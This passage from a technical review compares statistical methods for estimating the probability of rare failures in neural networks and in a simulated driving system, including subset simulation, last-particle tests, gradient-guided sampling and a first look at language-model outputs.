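We can put them back. The first population consists of independent draws and needs no moves, so the MNIST case takes $2{,}500 + 5 \times 250 \times 2{,}500$, or about 3.1 million evaluations. The saving shrinks from 750 times to about 3.6 times. This recount is not in the paper. Applied to all six cases, it gives:

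| Case | Samples listed | Evaluations with chain moves | Simple Monte Carlo | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, changed map | 15,000 | 3.1 million | $1.13 \times 10^{7}$ | 3.6 |
| MNIST, unchanged map | 27,500 | 6.3 million | $1.34 \times 10^{12}$ | 210,000 |
| CIFAR-10, changed map | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | none |
| CIFAR-10, unchanged map | 40,000 | 9.4 million | $7.22 \times 10^{15}$ | $8 \times 10^{8}$ |
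| CelebA, changed map | 35,000 | 8.1 million | $9.29 \times 10^{14}$ | $1 \times 10^{8}$ |
| CelebA, unchanged map | 80,000 | 19.4 million | $4.68 \times 10^{31}$ | $2 \times 10^{24}$ |

The correction makes no practical difference for the rarest failures, because no computer could perform $10^{31}$ evaluations, but it matters for more common ones. With these settings, simple Monte Carlo needs fewer evaluations than subset simulation for any failure more probable than about 1 in 40,000. The ordinary MNIST network in a later experiment had a typical changed-map probability of 2%, which subset simulation would need almost 70 times as many evaluations to measure with the same accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 case with changed maps, the probability was 45%, and subset simulation is identical to simple Monte Carlo, although the paper states that subset simulation needs fewer samples in all six cases.

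The 14% error is also calculated, using the formula for independent samples. The calculation assumes that 250 moves are enough to make each sample independent of its starting point. A table that assumes this independence should include the computation needed for the moves that produce it.

Au and Beck's long chains could give the same error in the MNIST case with fewer evaluations, about 51,000, if they had the moderate dependence that Zuev measured on engineering problems ($\gamma = 3$). There is no evidence that chains of images mix so well. In the paper's own sensitivity tests, the number of moves affected accuracy more than the population size or the level probability did, which suggests that a single move changes an image very little.

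The explanation method affects the running time even more. On one Nvidia A100 processor, 1,000 CelebA maps take 0.06 seconds with Gradient×Input and over 12 minutes with LIME. The paper reports an average probability of $e^{-41}$ for unchanged LIME maps on CelebA. At these speeds, using subset simulation to estimate a probability that small for a single photograph, with only 1,000 samples per level, would take about four minutes with Gradient×Input and 36 days with LIME. The genetic algorithm would need about four days with LIME.

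### How far down the estimates have been checked

The paper reports probabilities as natural logarithms, so −10 means about 1 in 22,000 and −30 means about 1 in $10^{13}$. Subset simulation stops at −100, a probability of $4 \times 10^{-44}$. If it has found no failure on an image by then, it records −100 for that image.

To check the method, Huang and colleagues drew 100 million random samples around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and counted the failures. Subset simulation's estimates, averaged over ten runs, closely followed these counts. This is better evidence than most applications of the method can provide, because the test used real networks with thousands of inputs instead of a formula with a known answer.

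The paper puts the limit of the check at a failure probability whose natural logarithm is about −17 to −18. But at −18, 100 million draws contain 1.5 failures on average, and the count has a relative error of about 80%. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, which corresponds to a logarithm of −13.8 with the same number of draws. Many of the published results lie between −30 and −100. At the speed of the MNIST test, which took 22 minutes for its 100 million draws, a check with 10% error at −30 would take more than 400 years.

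The sensitivity tests are a reason for caution about estimates beyond that range. When the logarithm of the failure probability was −3.87, 100 moves per level were enough for high precision. Rarer failures required more moves, and their estimates were more sensitive to every setting. Huang and colleagues chose 250 moves from tests in the range where they could count failures, then used the same number for failures that were rarer by 20 or more powers of ten.

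### When the search finds a failure and the estimate finds none

The clearest comparison of the two methods is for a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially, that is, on deliberately harmful perturbations. Subset simulation gave an average changed-map logarithm of −100 over 100 images, so it reached its floor on every image. But the worst correlations the genetic algorithm found averaged 0.25. If none of these correlations is negative, at least 38 of the 100 images must have had a correlation below 0.4, which counts as a failure.

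So failures exist in those balls, and subset simulation puts their total probability below $4 \times 10^{-44}$. That may be correct, since failures that an attacker could easily cause in the simplified linear classifier had a probability of only about $10^{-545}$ under random noise. But the chains may instead have climbed towards a harmless peak and missed the failure region. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A tester could find a lower limit on the region's probability by drawing noise in a small ball around the failing image and measuring how large the failure region is.

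The two methods also rank explanation methods differently. These are the changed-map results for VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10:

| Explanation method | Worst correlation found | Logarithm of failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.077 | −14.4 |
| DeepLift | 0.021 | −44.3 |
| GradCAM | 0.113 | −47.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | −53.5 |

DeepLift has the lowest worst-case correlation, but its failures are 13 orders of magnitude rarer than those of Gradient×Input. This makes it a poor choice here if manipulation is a concern, but there is little reason to avoid it if the only concern is random noise.

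Integrated Gradients did best on both measures for all four network types that Huang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to averaging, which smooths over places where the gradient changes abruptly. On 100 MNIST images, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients had the fewest changed-map failures, while Gradient×Input and Guided Backpropagation, a variant that passes on only positive gradients, did badly. But on MobileNetV2, DeepLift was the most failure-prone of the four methods. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average logarithm of the failure probability was −98.7 for GradCAM and −39.2 for Integrated Gradients, although these averages cover only 20 images.

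No method was best against both failures. Stability is a drawback when the classifier is wrong, because a method that averages over many images tends to give much the same map before and after a misclassification. The methods differed little on unchanged-map failures on MNIST, with a slight advantage for layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network one layer at a time.

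These are all averages of logarithms, so they can hide the images that fail most often. Suppose one image fails on 10% of draws and another is at the floor. Their average logarithm is about −51, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-22}$, but their average failure probability is 5%.

### What goes wrong in LIME

The black-box approach was most needed for LIME and SHAP, which did poorly. On MNIST, random noise produced a changed-map failure with a typical probability of 63% to 73%, so these failures were not rare events. On CIFAR-10, the typical probability was 1% to 3%. Huang and colleagues report that giving LIME and SHAP more samples per explanation did not help significantly, although for LIME on CelebA, increasing the samples from 50 to 500 reduced the typical probability from 31% to 0.4%.

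LIME divides an image into about 40 patches of similar pixels and then scores whole patches. Noise can shift the borders of the patches, and a further experiment suggests that these shifts cause LIME's maps to change. When Huang and colleagues kept the patches of the original image, the typical changed-map probability on MNIST fell from 69% to about $10^{-15}$, and on the other two data sets it fell to the floor.

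The paper concludes that the stability of explanations depends on the network's geometry and not on the explanation method. For LIME, this experiment supports nearly the opposite, because changing one preparatory step removed almost all of the random failures while the network stayed the same. LIME's own random sampling was still present, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of those failures. The worst case is less clear. With fixed patches, the genetic algorithm's average worst correlation rose from almost 0 to about 0.36 on MNIST and CelebA, but stayed at 0.0004 on CIFAR-10.

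### Training for steadier maps

If a map is simply the gradient of the loss $\ell$, the same property of the network limits changes in the map and changes in the classification. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two inputs. Within a ball of radius $r$, the map can then change by at most $Kr$, and the loss by at most

$$|\ell(x') - \ell(x)| \le \lVert\nabla \ell(x)\rVert\, r + \tfrac{K}{2}\, r^2 .$$

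The constant $K$ measures how sharply the loss curves, so a training penalty on curvature should help both the classification and the explanation. A penalty on the size of the gradient directly affects only the classification. This argument is about upper limits, and in practice the curvature penalty acts at the training images, not everywhere in the ball.

The experiments broadly agree with it. On CIFAR-10, a gradient penalty lowered the changed-map logarithm only from −18.6 to −21.8, while a curvature penalty lowered it to −99.2. Adversarial training, which is designed only for classification, lowered it to −100. On MNIST, adversarial training gave the best result, lowering the logarithm from −3.9 to −28.7.

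Huang and colleagues call the effect of adversarial training on explanations surprising and note that it reduces accuracy. On the test images, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 70.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 91.7% to 78.9% for CelebA, but only from 99.1% to 98.9% for MNIST. Whether that is worth paying depends on the question, as the CelebA results for changed maps show:

| Training | Test accuracy | Worst correlation found | Logarithm of failure probability |
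|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 0.08 | −21.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.2% | 0.06 | −70.2 |
| Curvature penalty | 90.4% | 0.09 | −100 |
| Adversarial | 78.9% | 0.55 | −100 |

The curvature penalty protects explanations against random noise as well as anyone can measure, but it lowers accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and gives almost no protection against a deliberate search for failures. Only adversarial training raises the average worst correlation found by that search above the failure threshold.

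Adversarial training can reduce unchanged-map failures without improving the maps, because these failures require a misclassification and the training makes misclassification rarer. On all three data sets, it lowered the log probability of misclassification by more than that of unchanged-map failures, though the floor distorts the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The worst cases that the genetic algorithm found on those two data sets hardly improved, with the maps of misclassified images still reaching average correlations of 0.80 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 before.

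Other research has found the same link between robust classification and explanations. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites studies in which robust classifiers had attributions that better matched what people consider relevant, and others in which training for robust explanations made classification more robust. It also points out that such work judges explanations by how inputs relate to outputs, not by the causal organisation of the network's computation, so an attribution map can be stable under noise and still give the wrong reason for the network's answer.

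### What later work took up

Zhao, one of the study's four researchers, described it in early 2025 as the first and so far only extension of probabilistic robustness to explanations. Later papers have mostly taken up the search for the worst case. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), which attacks networks meant to be interpretable by design, cites the study as a black-box method for crafting adversarial examples and doesn't mention its probabilities. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites it on robustness but describes a different measure, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, estimated from 30 samples. There is a 74% chance that 30 samples would miss a failure that occurs on 1% of draws.

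Later work still pairs random noise with a deliberate search, but with other tools. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how stable its maps are under uniform noise and then under an attack of the same radius. The attack follows the gradient from several starting points to find a perturbation that changes the map. The search penalizes perturbations that change the class, and if the final one still does, the program shrinks it until the original class returns. Following the gradient suits a method built on gradients, but it would not work directly for LIME or SHAP. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews random-noise measures that compare the explanations of perturbed inputs or relate the change in an explanation to the change in the input. These measures describe how much explanations vary, not the probability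 of a rare failure.

In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) apply genetic search to text, looking for the fewest word replacements that change a LIME explanation by a set amount without changing the predicted class. In one example, a short text about dogs and tennis, replacing only "play" with "toy" left the explanation 28.9% similar to the original. Another attack on the same text replaced four words and reduced the similarity to 26.5%. Counting replacements is more useful than checking whether an attack exists, because an explanation that changes this much after one replacement is clearly worse than one that takes four.

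Unchanged maps have received much less attention. Burger and Walter mention a related question, how much a text can change while its explanation stays the same, but set it aside to keep their results comparable with earlier work. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) tests explanations on the photograph collections CIFAR-10, ImageNet and COCO, but scores only pairs of images with the same predicted class. This excludes the pairs whose predicted class changes, where a steady map could hide a wrong answer. Under some perturbations, fewer than 0.1% of pairs keep the same predicted class, and the paper includes a warning that the scores then rest on very few cases.

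## What has been measured in image classifiers, collision-avoidance networks and driving systems?

Huang and colleagues took their version of subset simulation from Webb and colleagues, who applied the method to neural networks in 2018 under its statistical name, adaptive multilevel splitting. The 2018 tests included 500 problems for which mathematical proofs had already shown whether a failure exists.

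### Problems with known answers

The network in these problems takes six numbers that describe the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. Each problem sets a range of inputs and a condition that the network's output must satisfy over that range. The network is small enough for a program called a formal verifier to prove or disprove that the condition holds. A failing input exists in 172 of the problems and in none of the other 328.

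Webb and colleagues treated every input in the permitted range as equally likely. They ran subset simulation with 10,000 samples per level, a level probability of 0.1 and 1,000 Markov chain moves per sample, and compared it with simple Monte Carlo using ten billion samples. Neither method found a failure in the 328 problems that had none. Subset simulation found a failing input in each of the other 172, while simple Monte Carlo found none in eight of them. A typical run of subset simulation took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for simple Monte Carlo.

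With these settings, refilling the population once takes 10 million runs of the network, so measuring a probability of $10^{-6}$ takes about 50 million runs, which is still 200 times fewer than 10 billion.

The proofs confirm that failures exist but don't show how probable they are. Where simple Monte Carlo found enough failures to count, its estimates agreed with those of subset simulation. Ten billion draws have at least a 95% chance of catching any failure more probable than about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so the eight failures that simple Monte Carlo missed are probably rarer than that, and it could not confirm their estimated probabilities. The published error bars are barely visible, but they show three standard errors of an average over 30 runs, and the standard deviation of a single run is nearly twice that.

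Raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 biased the estimates for the rarer failures, although in theory it should have made them more precise. One likely reason is that a higher $\rho$ needs more levels, and the errors from imperfect mixing can build up from level to level. A probability of $10^{-6}$ takes about 20 levels at $\rho = 0.5$, compared with 6 at $\rho = 0.1$. Giving each sample 1,000 moves instead of 100 made little difference at $\rho = 0.1$ but a large difference at the higher values. These comparisons cover only failures with probabilities above about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which simple Monte Carlo could measure accurately.

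### Longer chains for larger inputs

Six inputs are few compared with the thousands in an image. On MNIST digits, estimates for a small network needed 250 moves per sample for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy. CIFAR-10 photographs have about four times as many input values and needed more moves, so Webb and colleagues tested up to 2,000. Huang and colleagues later used 250 for all their data sets.

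The largest test used a network with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Only 300 samples fitted into memory at once. Subset simulation took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with simple Monte Carlo, which took an hour for 5 million draws. With that many draws, simple Monte Carlo has a relative error of 10% at a probability of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and 45% at $10^{-6}$, so it can't confirm estimates much below $10^{-6}$. Subset simulation with 300 samples would have a relative error of about 42% at $10^{-6}$, even if the samples were independent.

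Webb and colleagues also estimated a network's failure probability at several points during training, for noise of radius 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 around each of 50 test images. They first trained the network on MNIST in the ordinary way for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They then trained it for another 100 with a method by Wong and Kolter that limits the worst loss within a norm ball, whose radius they increased from 0.01 to 0.1.

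At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the network was already robust on most images before it was trained against small perturbations. At 0.2, this training made failures rarer. At 0.3, the network started to become more vulnerable after about 20 epochs of training, which a test at the training radius alone would have missed. Results also varied between images in ways the medians don't show, and at least one image was still not robust at the training radius when training ended.

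Wong and Kolter's method can also prove that some images have no failing input in the ball. The proportion of images it certifies is a lower bound on the proportion that are safe. The proportion on which subset simulation finds no failure is an upper bound, because any image with a failure is unsafe. This bound holds even if the chains miss some failures. But a pass shows that an image's failure probability is below the chosen minimum only if the chains missed nothing.

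The proofs also ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 before epoch 32, while subset simulation worked throughout.

### From an estimate to a test

A tester may only need to know whether the failure probability is below some limit $p_c$. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) adapted the last particle algorithm to test this. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring sample with a copy of a surviving one, then uses a Markov chain to move the copy without letting its score fall below that of the removed sample.

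Suppose for now that every replacement is an independent draw from the distribution above that score. Each removal then lowers the logarithm of the remaining probability by a random amount that averages $1/N$. If the true failure probability is $p$, the number of removals $R$ before all $N$ samples are failures follows a Poisson distribution,

$$R \sim \text{Poisson}\big(N \ln(1/p)\big).$$

Rarer failures take more removals to reach, so the tester certifies the network if the samples have not all reached failure after $m$ removals. The tester chooses $m$ so that a network with $p = p_c$ passes with probability $\alpha$. A network with a higher failure probability is even less likely to pass, so the risk of wrongly certifying a network is at most $\alpha$.

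With two samples, a limit of $10^{-10}$ and a 1% risk, a network exactly at the limit takes 46 removals on average, and $m$ is 64. At 40 chain moves per replacement, the test takes about 2,560 runs of the network. Simple Monte Carlo would need 46 billion draws without a failure to give the same assurance.

The test is also strict, because by the same formula a network has a 90% chance of passing only if its failure probability is about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ or lower, far below the limit. With 20 samples, a failure probability of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ is low enough, but the test takes eight times as many removals.

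Although two samples are enough for a test, they are far too few for an estimate. The algorithm estimates $p$ as $(1-1/N)^R$, so with two samples each of the $R$ removals halves the estimate. At a true probability of $10^{-10}$, a typical run gives $2^{-46}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-14}$, which is 7,000 times too low. The estimate is still unbiased because a few runs give values that are far too high.

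For a limit of $10^{-10}$, Tit and colleagues' algorithm needs roughly 3,200 runs of the network in total, and Webb and colleagues' needs roughly 10 million, about 3,000 times as many. Tit and colleagues put the saving at four orders of magnitude, but they compare runs per iteration (about 50 against a million), and their algorithm needs more iterations. Webb and colleagues' algorithm also produces an estimate of the failure probability.

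The guarantee holds for any number of samples, but it is exact only when the replacement samples are independent. In practice, the errors approach their calculated values as the number of chain moves grows. With two samples there is only one survivor to copy, so the search can easily miss a failure region that neither sample is near.

The chain itself avoids one of the problems of high dimensions. It represents the noise by standard normal numbers $g$ and proposes

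$$g' = \frac{g + \sigma n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

where $n$ is fresh normal noise and $\sigma$ sets the step size. Dividing by the square root keeps the variance at 1, so the move preserves the normal distribution in any number of dimensions, and the algorithm only has to check the score. A simple formula then converts each number into uniform noise inside the norm ball.

### What the test certified

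Tit and colleagues compared their test with a formal verifier on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks to replace a two-gigabyte table of decisions such as "weak left" or "strong right". The comparison covered five safety properties on each network, for a total of 225 cases. The test used two samples and a limit of $10^{-50}$.

The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe and nine that it had rejected. The verifier reached no answer in six other cases, of which the test certified two and found failures in four. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions.

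Tit and colleagues attribute the nine disagreements to a limit that was not low enough, which would mean the failures are rarer than $10^{-50}$. But each network has only five inputs, so a cube-shaped failure region of that probability would span about one ten-billionth of the permitted range in each direction, which is usually finer than 32-bit numbers can represent. Failures exactly on a boundary could explain some of the cases. The chains may also have missed larger regions, and repeating the same search might not reveal that.

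On MNIST, the verifier was a faster one that leaves some images undecided. At a radius of 0.1, it proved that 22% of images had no failing input, while the statistical test certified 85%. Since the test found a real failure on every image it rejected, the proportion of safe images lies between 22% and 85%. At a radius of 0.015, the range was 82% to 99%.

The test also worked on ImageNet photographs, with a limit of $10^{-15}$. At a radius of 0.02, it certified 71 of 100 images for MobileNet, using an average of 1,388 runs and about 21 seconds per image. For the larger ResNet50, it certified 81, using an average of 1,537 runs and about 34 seconds per image. A tester can make better use of a graphics processor by processing several images in parallel.

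### Moves that follow the gradient

The chains described so far move in random directions, but a neural network can also provide the gradient of its score, which points towards higher scores. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses this gradient to make better moves.

Subset simulation's hard levels are a poor fit for this. Above a level, the target density depends only on the input distribution and so gives no direction towards failure. Tit and colleagues replaced the levels with weights that change smoothly:

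$$\pi_\beta(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{-\beta V(x)}, \qquad V(x) = \max\{-s(x),\,0\}.$$

Failing inputs always have a weight of 1. An input that scores −4 has a weight of $e^{-4}$ (about 2%) when $\beta = 1$ and six in a million when $\beta = 3$. As $\beta$ rises, the samples concentrate on failures. At each increase from $\beta$ to $\beta'$, the algorithm averages $e^{-(\beta'-\beta)V(x)}$ over the samples, and the product of these averages estimates the failure probability.

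Tit and colleagues moved the samples with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats a sample like a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for several steps using the gradient, and then accepts or rejects the end point. They also tested Langevin moves, which take a single step. A small genetic algorithm tunes the step size and the number of steps during the run, which helps the probability estimate without changing what it measures.

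On one MNIST problem, the gradient method reached the reference probability with 10 moves per stage, while subset simulation needed at least 500. Tit and colleagues count each gradient as two runs of the network, so with the same number of samples and stages, Langevin moves would reduce computation at most 25-fold. Hamiltonian moves with several steps would reduce it by less. On a linear problem with a known probability of $10^{-6}$, the gradient method lost its advantage when every method had a large budget, but it kept the advantage when the probability was $10^{-12}$.

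The reference probability on MNIST came from a long run of the gradient method itself. The other methods approached the same value as their chains grew longer, which makes it more credible. When the chains were too short, subset simulation underestimated the probabilities, which makes a network look safer than it is.

The difference was larger on ImageNet. For one image and a ResNet18, subset simulation estimated the probability as zero even with many samples and long chains, while the gradient method gave a positive estimate. For another image and a MobileNetV2, random moves again underestimated the probability. A version with the smooth weights but random moves did worse than the gradient versions on both networks, so the gradient itself helped. However, this evidence comes from only two images, and the method needs access to the network's internals.

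Gradients can also guide importance sampling. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses an attack to find vulnerable inputs and then samples around them. The paper reports accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attack finding the right regions and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

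### A driving system in simulation

A driving system combines neural networks with conventional planning and control software, so it usually has no single gradient to follow. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) therefore tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI, as a black box in the driving simulator CARLA.

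Each simulation put OpenPilot on a highway with five other cars for up to ten seconds. The weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behaviour varied according to a model of normal traffic. The score was the shortest time to collision during the simulation. A score below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure, whether or not the cars touched.

About one simulation in 10,000 failed. A simulation covers about 200 metres at typical speeds, so this is one failure per 1,250 miles. The reference count used roughly 160,000 random simulations, which at that rate would include about 16 failures and give a relative error of 25%.

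Subset simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of random simulations. With independent samples and $\rho = 0.1$, it would reduce the variance at this probability by a factor of about 70. For events more common than one in 1,000, simple Monte Carlo worked better.

The paper's headline saving of two orders of magnitude comes from an extra step in which Norden and colleagues trained a generative model on the failures that subset simulation had found, then used it for importance sampling. The model produced the most dangerous events about 1,000 times as often as random simulation did. Because it was trained on those failures, it may rarely generate a kind of failure that subset simulation missed.

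The failures fell into four groups, one for each combination of sunlight or rain with low or high relative speed. Failures in rain were typically about twice as likely as failures in direct sunlight. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera and the vision system correctly gave a very uncertain estimate of where the car ahead was, but the planning software used that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed this failure.

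The figure of 1,250 miles applies only to the 2019 software in this simulator, not to OpenPilot on real roads. Most cars with OpenPilot used radar, which might have prevented some of the crashes, but CARLA had no radar model at the time. The tests also left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops paying attention. If the traffic model makes dangerous manoeuvres too common or too rare, the estimated failure rate will be wrong however well the algorithm samples.

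A later paper on driving, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), also uses importance sampling. It introduces *deep importance sampling*, which uses a neural network to choose the sampling distribution and needs 1/43 as many samples as simple Monte Carlo.

### Searching for the worst crash

A genetic algorithm could search the same simulator for the most dangerous scenario. Each candidate would specify the weather, starting positions and driver behaviours, and its fitness could be the negative of the time to collision. Crossover might combine the low sun of one scenario with the sudden braking of another. The algorithm would need only the permitted range of each quantity, not a traffic model.

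Suppose a crash requires heavy rain, a particular gap between cars and a badly timed lane change, with a combined probability of $10^{-12}$. Subset simulation could miss it among more common failures, while a genetic algorithm can search for it directly. Engineers could replay the resulting scenario, and it would remain a failure however wrong the traffic model was. The fitness function could also reward a higher impact speed, to find the most severe crash rather than the closest approach.

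Engineers learn little about a driving system from showing that a crash is possible, because another driver can always cause one that no system could avoid. The constraints on the other cars therefore largely determine what a search finds. If those constraints allow every physically possible manoeuvre, the worst case may be a car that swerves into OpenPilot at full speed. Norden and colleagues object that searches for any failure often return exotic scenarios like this, which don't help engineers decide what to fix first.

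Subset simulation can rank failures by how likely they are, as it did for rain and sunlight, and estimate how often they happen per mile, while a genetic algorithm can do neither. These frequencies are useful to a manufacturer deciding which problem to fix first. They aren't needed to show that a system breaks a safety rule that must hold in every permitted scenario, because one counterexample shows that.

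### Which estimator do researchers use now?

An image classifier's *probabilistic robustness* is the chance that its prediction stays correct under random noise. Most recent work on it does not use subset simulation. Zhao's survey from early 2025 lists 15 studies and their estimation methods. Four use splitting, six use simple Monte Carlo, and one of these uses both. Others calculate bounds from the network's layers.

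Simple Monte Carlo is enough when a study compares averages over thousands of images, because some images fail often and dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues used it to evaluate the models in their benchmark. Adversarial training usually beat methods designed for random noise. On CIFAR-10, at a noise radius of 0.12, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training kept its correct answer on 94.9% of noise draws, compared with 70.5% after training with uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness.

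That comparison covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose a measure called *tower robustness* that includes all images. It is the probability that the network correctly classifies a random point in the norm ball around a random image. The name comes from the tower law of probability, which says that the overall probability is the average of the probabilities for the individual images.

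The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The table applies the idea to Zhang and colleagues' figures for ResNet-18 by multiplying accuracy on clean images by the share of correct answers that stay correct under uniform noise. The products slightly understate tower robustness because noise sometimes corrects a wrong answer. CVaR training concentrates on the random draws with the highest losses.

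| Training | Correct without noise | Correct at radius 0.03 | Correct at radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Adversarial training comes last at the small radius, because it makes more mistakes on clean images, but first by a wide margin at the large radius. Mu and Lim also found CVaR ahead of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 0.03, with guaranteed levels of over 90.6% for CVaR and slightly above 80% for adversarial training. Their ordinary network came below both, which one would not expect from the table.

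To obtain guarantees, Mu and Lim test each image separately. They draw random points around it and use an exact binomial test to decide whether its failure probability is at most $\kappa$, with an error risk of $\alpha$. If a share $A$ of the images passes, tower robustness is at least

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{A-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

With the default of 0.1 for both $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, even a network that passes on every image gets a guarantee of only 74%. Part of the shortfall comes from a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be $1-\alpha$, which would raise the guarantee to 90%. The printed bound is still valid, but lower than necessary. Smaller values of $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ also raise the guarantee, but they require more draws per image.

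A simpler way to measure tower robustness is to draw one noisy version of each of 10,000 test images and count the correct answers. If 90% are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. The separate tests are more useful for finding out how many images fail often, but they can't measure rare failures. Showing with a 1% error risk that one image's failure probability is below $10^{-6}$ would take 4.6 million draws without a failure.

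Mu and Lim also argue that the exact test is safer than a common approximation, but their example does not show this. With two failures in 30 draws, the approximation puts the failure probability above 1.5%, yet they read this as evidence that the probability is below 1%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that testers rarely know the real distribution of the input noise. Their method searches a permitted set of distributions for the one that makes the network fail most often, then estimates the failure probability by simple Monte Carlo. If the set contains every distribution in the norm ball, the result is the same as in worst-case evaluation, because the noise can always be the one perturbation that causes a failure. With a smaller set, the result lies between the worst case and the failure probability for any particular distribution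 in the set.

In practice, Wang and colleagues search among mixtures of a limited number of normal distributions, adjusted to fit inside the ball. On three image collections and several standard networks, this search gave lower robustness estimates than the usual noise distributions did. It may still miss a worse distribution, so the estimate is more cautious than usual but not a guaranteed lower limit on robustness.

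Subset simulation is still used for failures too rare to count, and researchers are still extending it, as *SCARCE* (2026) does for language models, but it now has more competition. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) calls splitting methods "natural baselines" but proposes importance sampling instead, because splitting often needs carefully designed levels and moves. For image classifiers whose gradients are available, gradient-guided sampling did better than subset simulation in the 2023 results, especially on large networks. Subset simulation has the clearest advantage when a tester can only run the system and read a score, as with OpenPilot, and failures are rarer than about one in 1,000.

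## Can the method estimate rare outputs of language models?

Subset simulation can estimate rare outputs of small language models, but so far with much larger errors than for images. Its Markov chain relies on small changes to the input that barely affect the score. A pixel value can move by a thousandth, but the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. That can reverse the meaning, as when "the brakes are now working" becomes "the brakes are not working". The next change is therefore likely to lower a high score, so the tester rejects most moves and the samples hardly spread.

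The score is also harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier, whose logits show how close it is to a wrong answer. A language model's failure, such as a false claim about a medicine, may be a property of the whole answer. If a judge marks each answer only as true or false, subset simulation has no intermediate levels to use.

Chance can also enter in two places, because both the prompt and the answer may be random. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$, and $P(F \mid x)$ the probability that the model's answer to it is a failure. The overall failure probability is

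$$P(F) = \sum_x D(x)\,P(F \mid x).$$

If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, its answer to a given prompt never varies, so the prompt's failure probability $P(F \mid x)$ is 0 or 1 and only the choice of prompt is random. If the tester fixes the prompt and the model samples its tokens, only the answer is random. A failure probability of one in a million could therefore mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails once in a million answers. Repeating one prompt millions of times can reveal failures that depend on the random choice of tokens, but it can't reveal other prompts that always fail.

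### Moving through activations instead of text

Parulekar and Liu study random prompts and a model that always picks the most likely token. They avoid the problem of discrete text by running the Markov chain inside the model. Their method is called gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS). The "GA" does not stand for "genetic algorithm", and the method uses no crossover.

Just before computing its logits, each of their models reduces the whole prompt to 512 numbers, called the final *activation*, which can vary continuously. The last step converts these numbers into a logit for each of 48,262 tokens. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so the tester can compute it from the activation without rerunning the rest of the model.

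Some of the 512 numbers vary far more than others, so a step that is tiny for one would be huge for another. Parulekar and Liu therefore record the activations for 65,536 random prompts and *whiten* them. With $\mu$ for their mean, $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix and $A$ for a matrix such that $AA^\top = \Sigma$, they write each activation as

$$a = \mu + uA^\top .$$

The coordinates of $u$ are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, so the same step size suits them all.

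The Metropolis–Hastings rule also needs the density of $u$. The tester chooses the density of pixel noise, but nobody has a formula for the density of a language model's activations. Parulekar and Liu approximate it with a *prior* that treats the coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This bell curve has heavy tails, so a value above 5 has a probability of about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a standard normal variable.

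Each move adds random noise and a small push along the gradient of the prior's log density:

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the prior density, $h$ sets the step size and $\xi$ is standard normal noise. The level check and the Metropolis–Hastings rule then work as usual. The gradient pulls samples back towards typical activations, and only the rising levels drive them towards the target token. Tit and colleagues' gradient moves for image classifiers also use the gradient of the score, which pushes samples towards failure.

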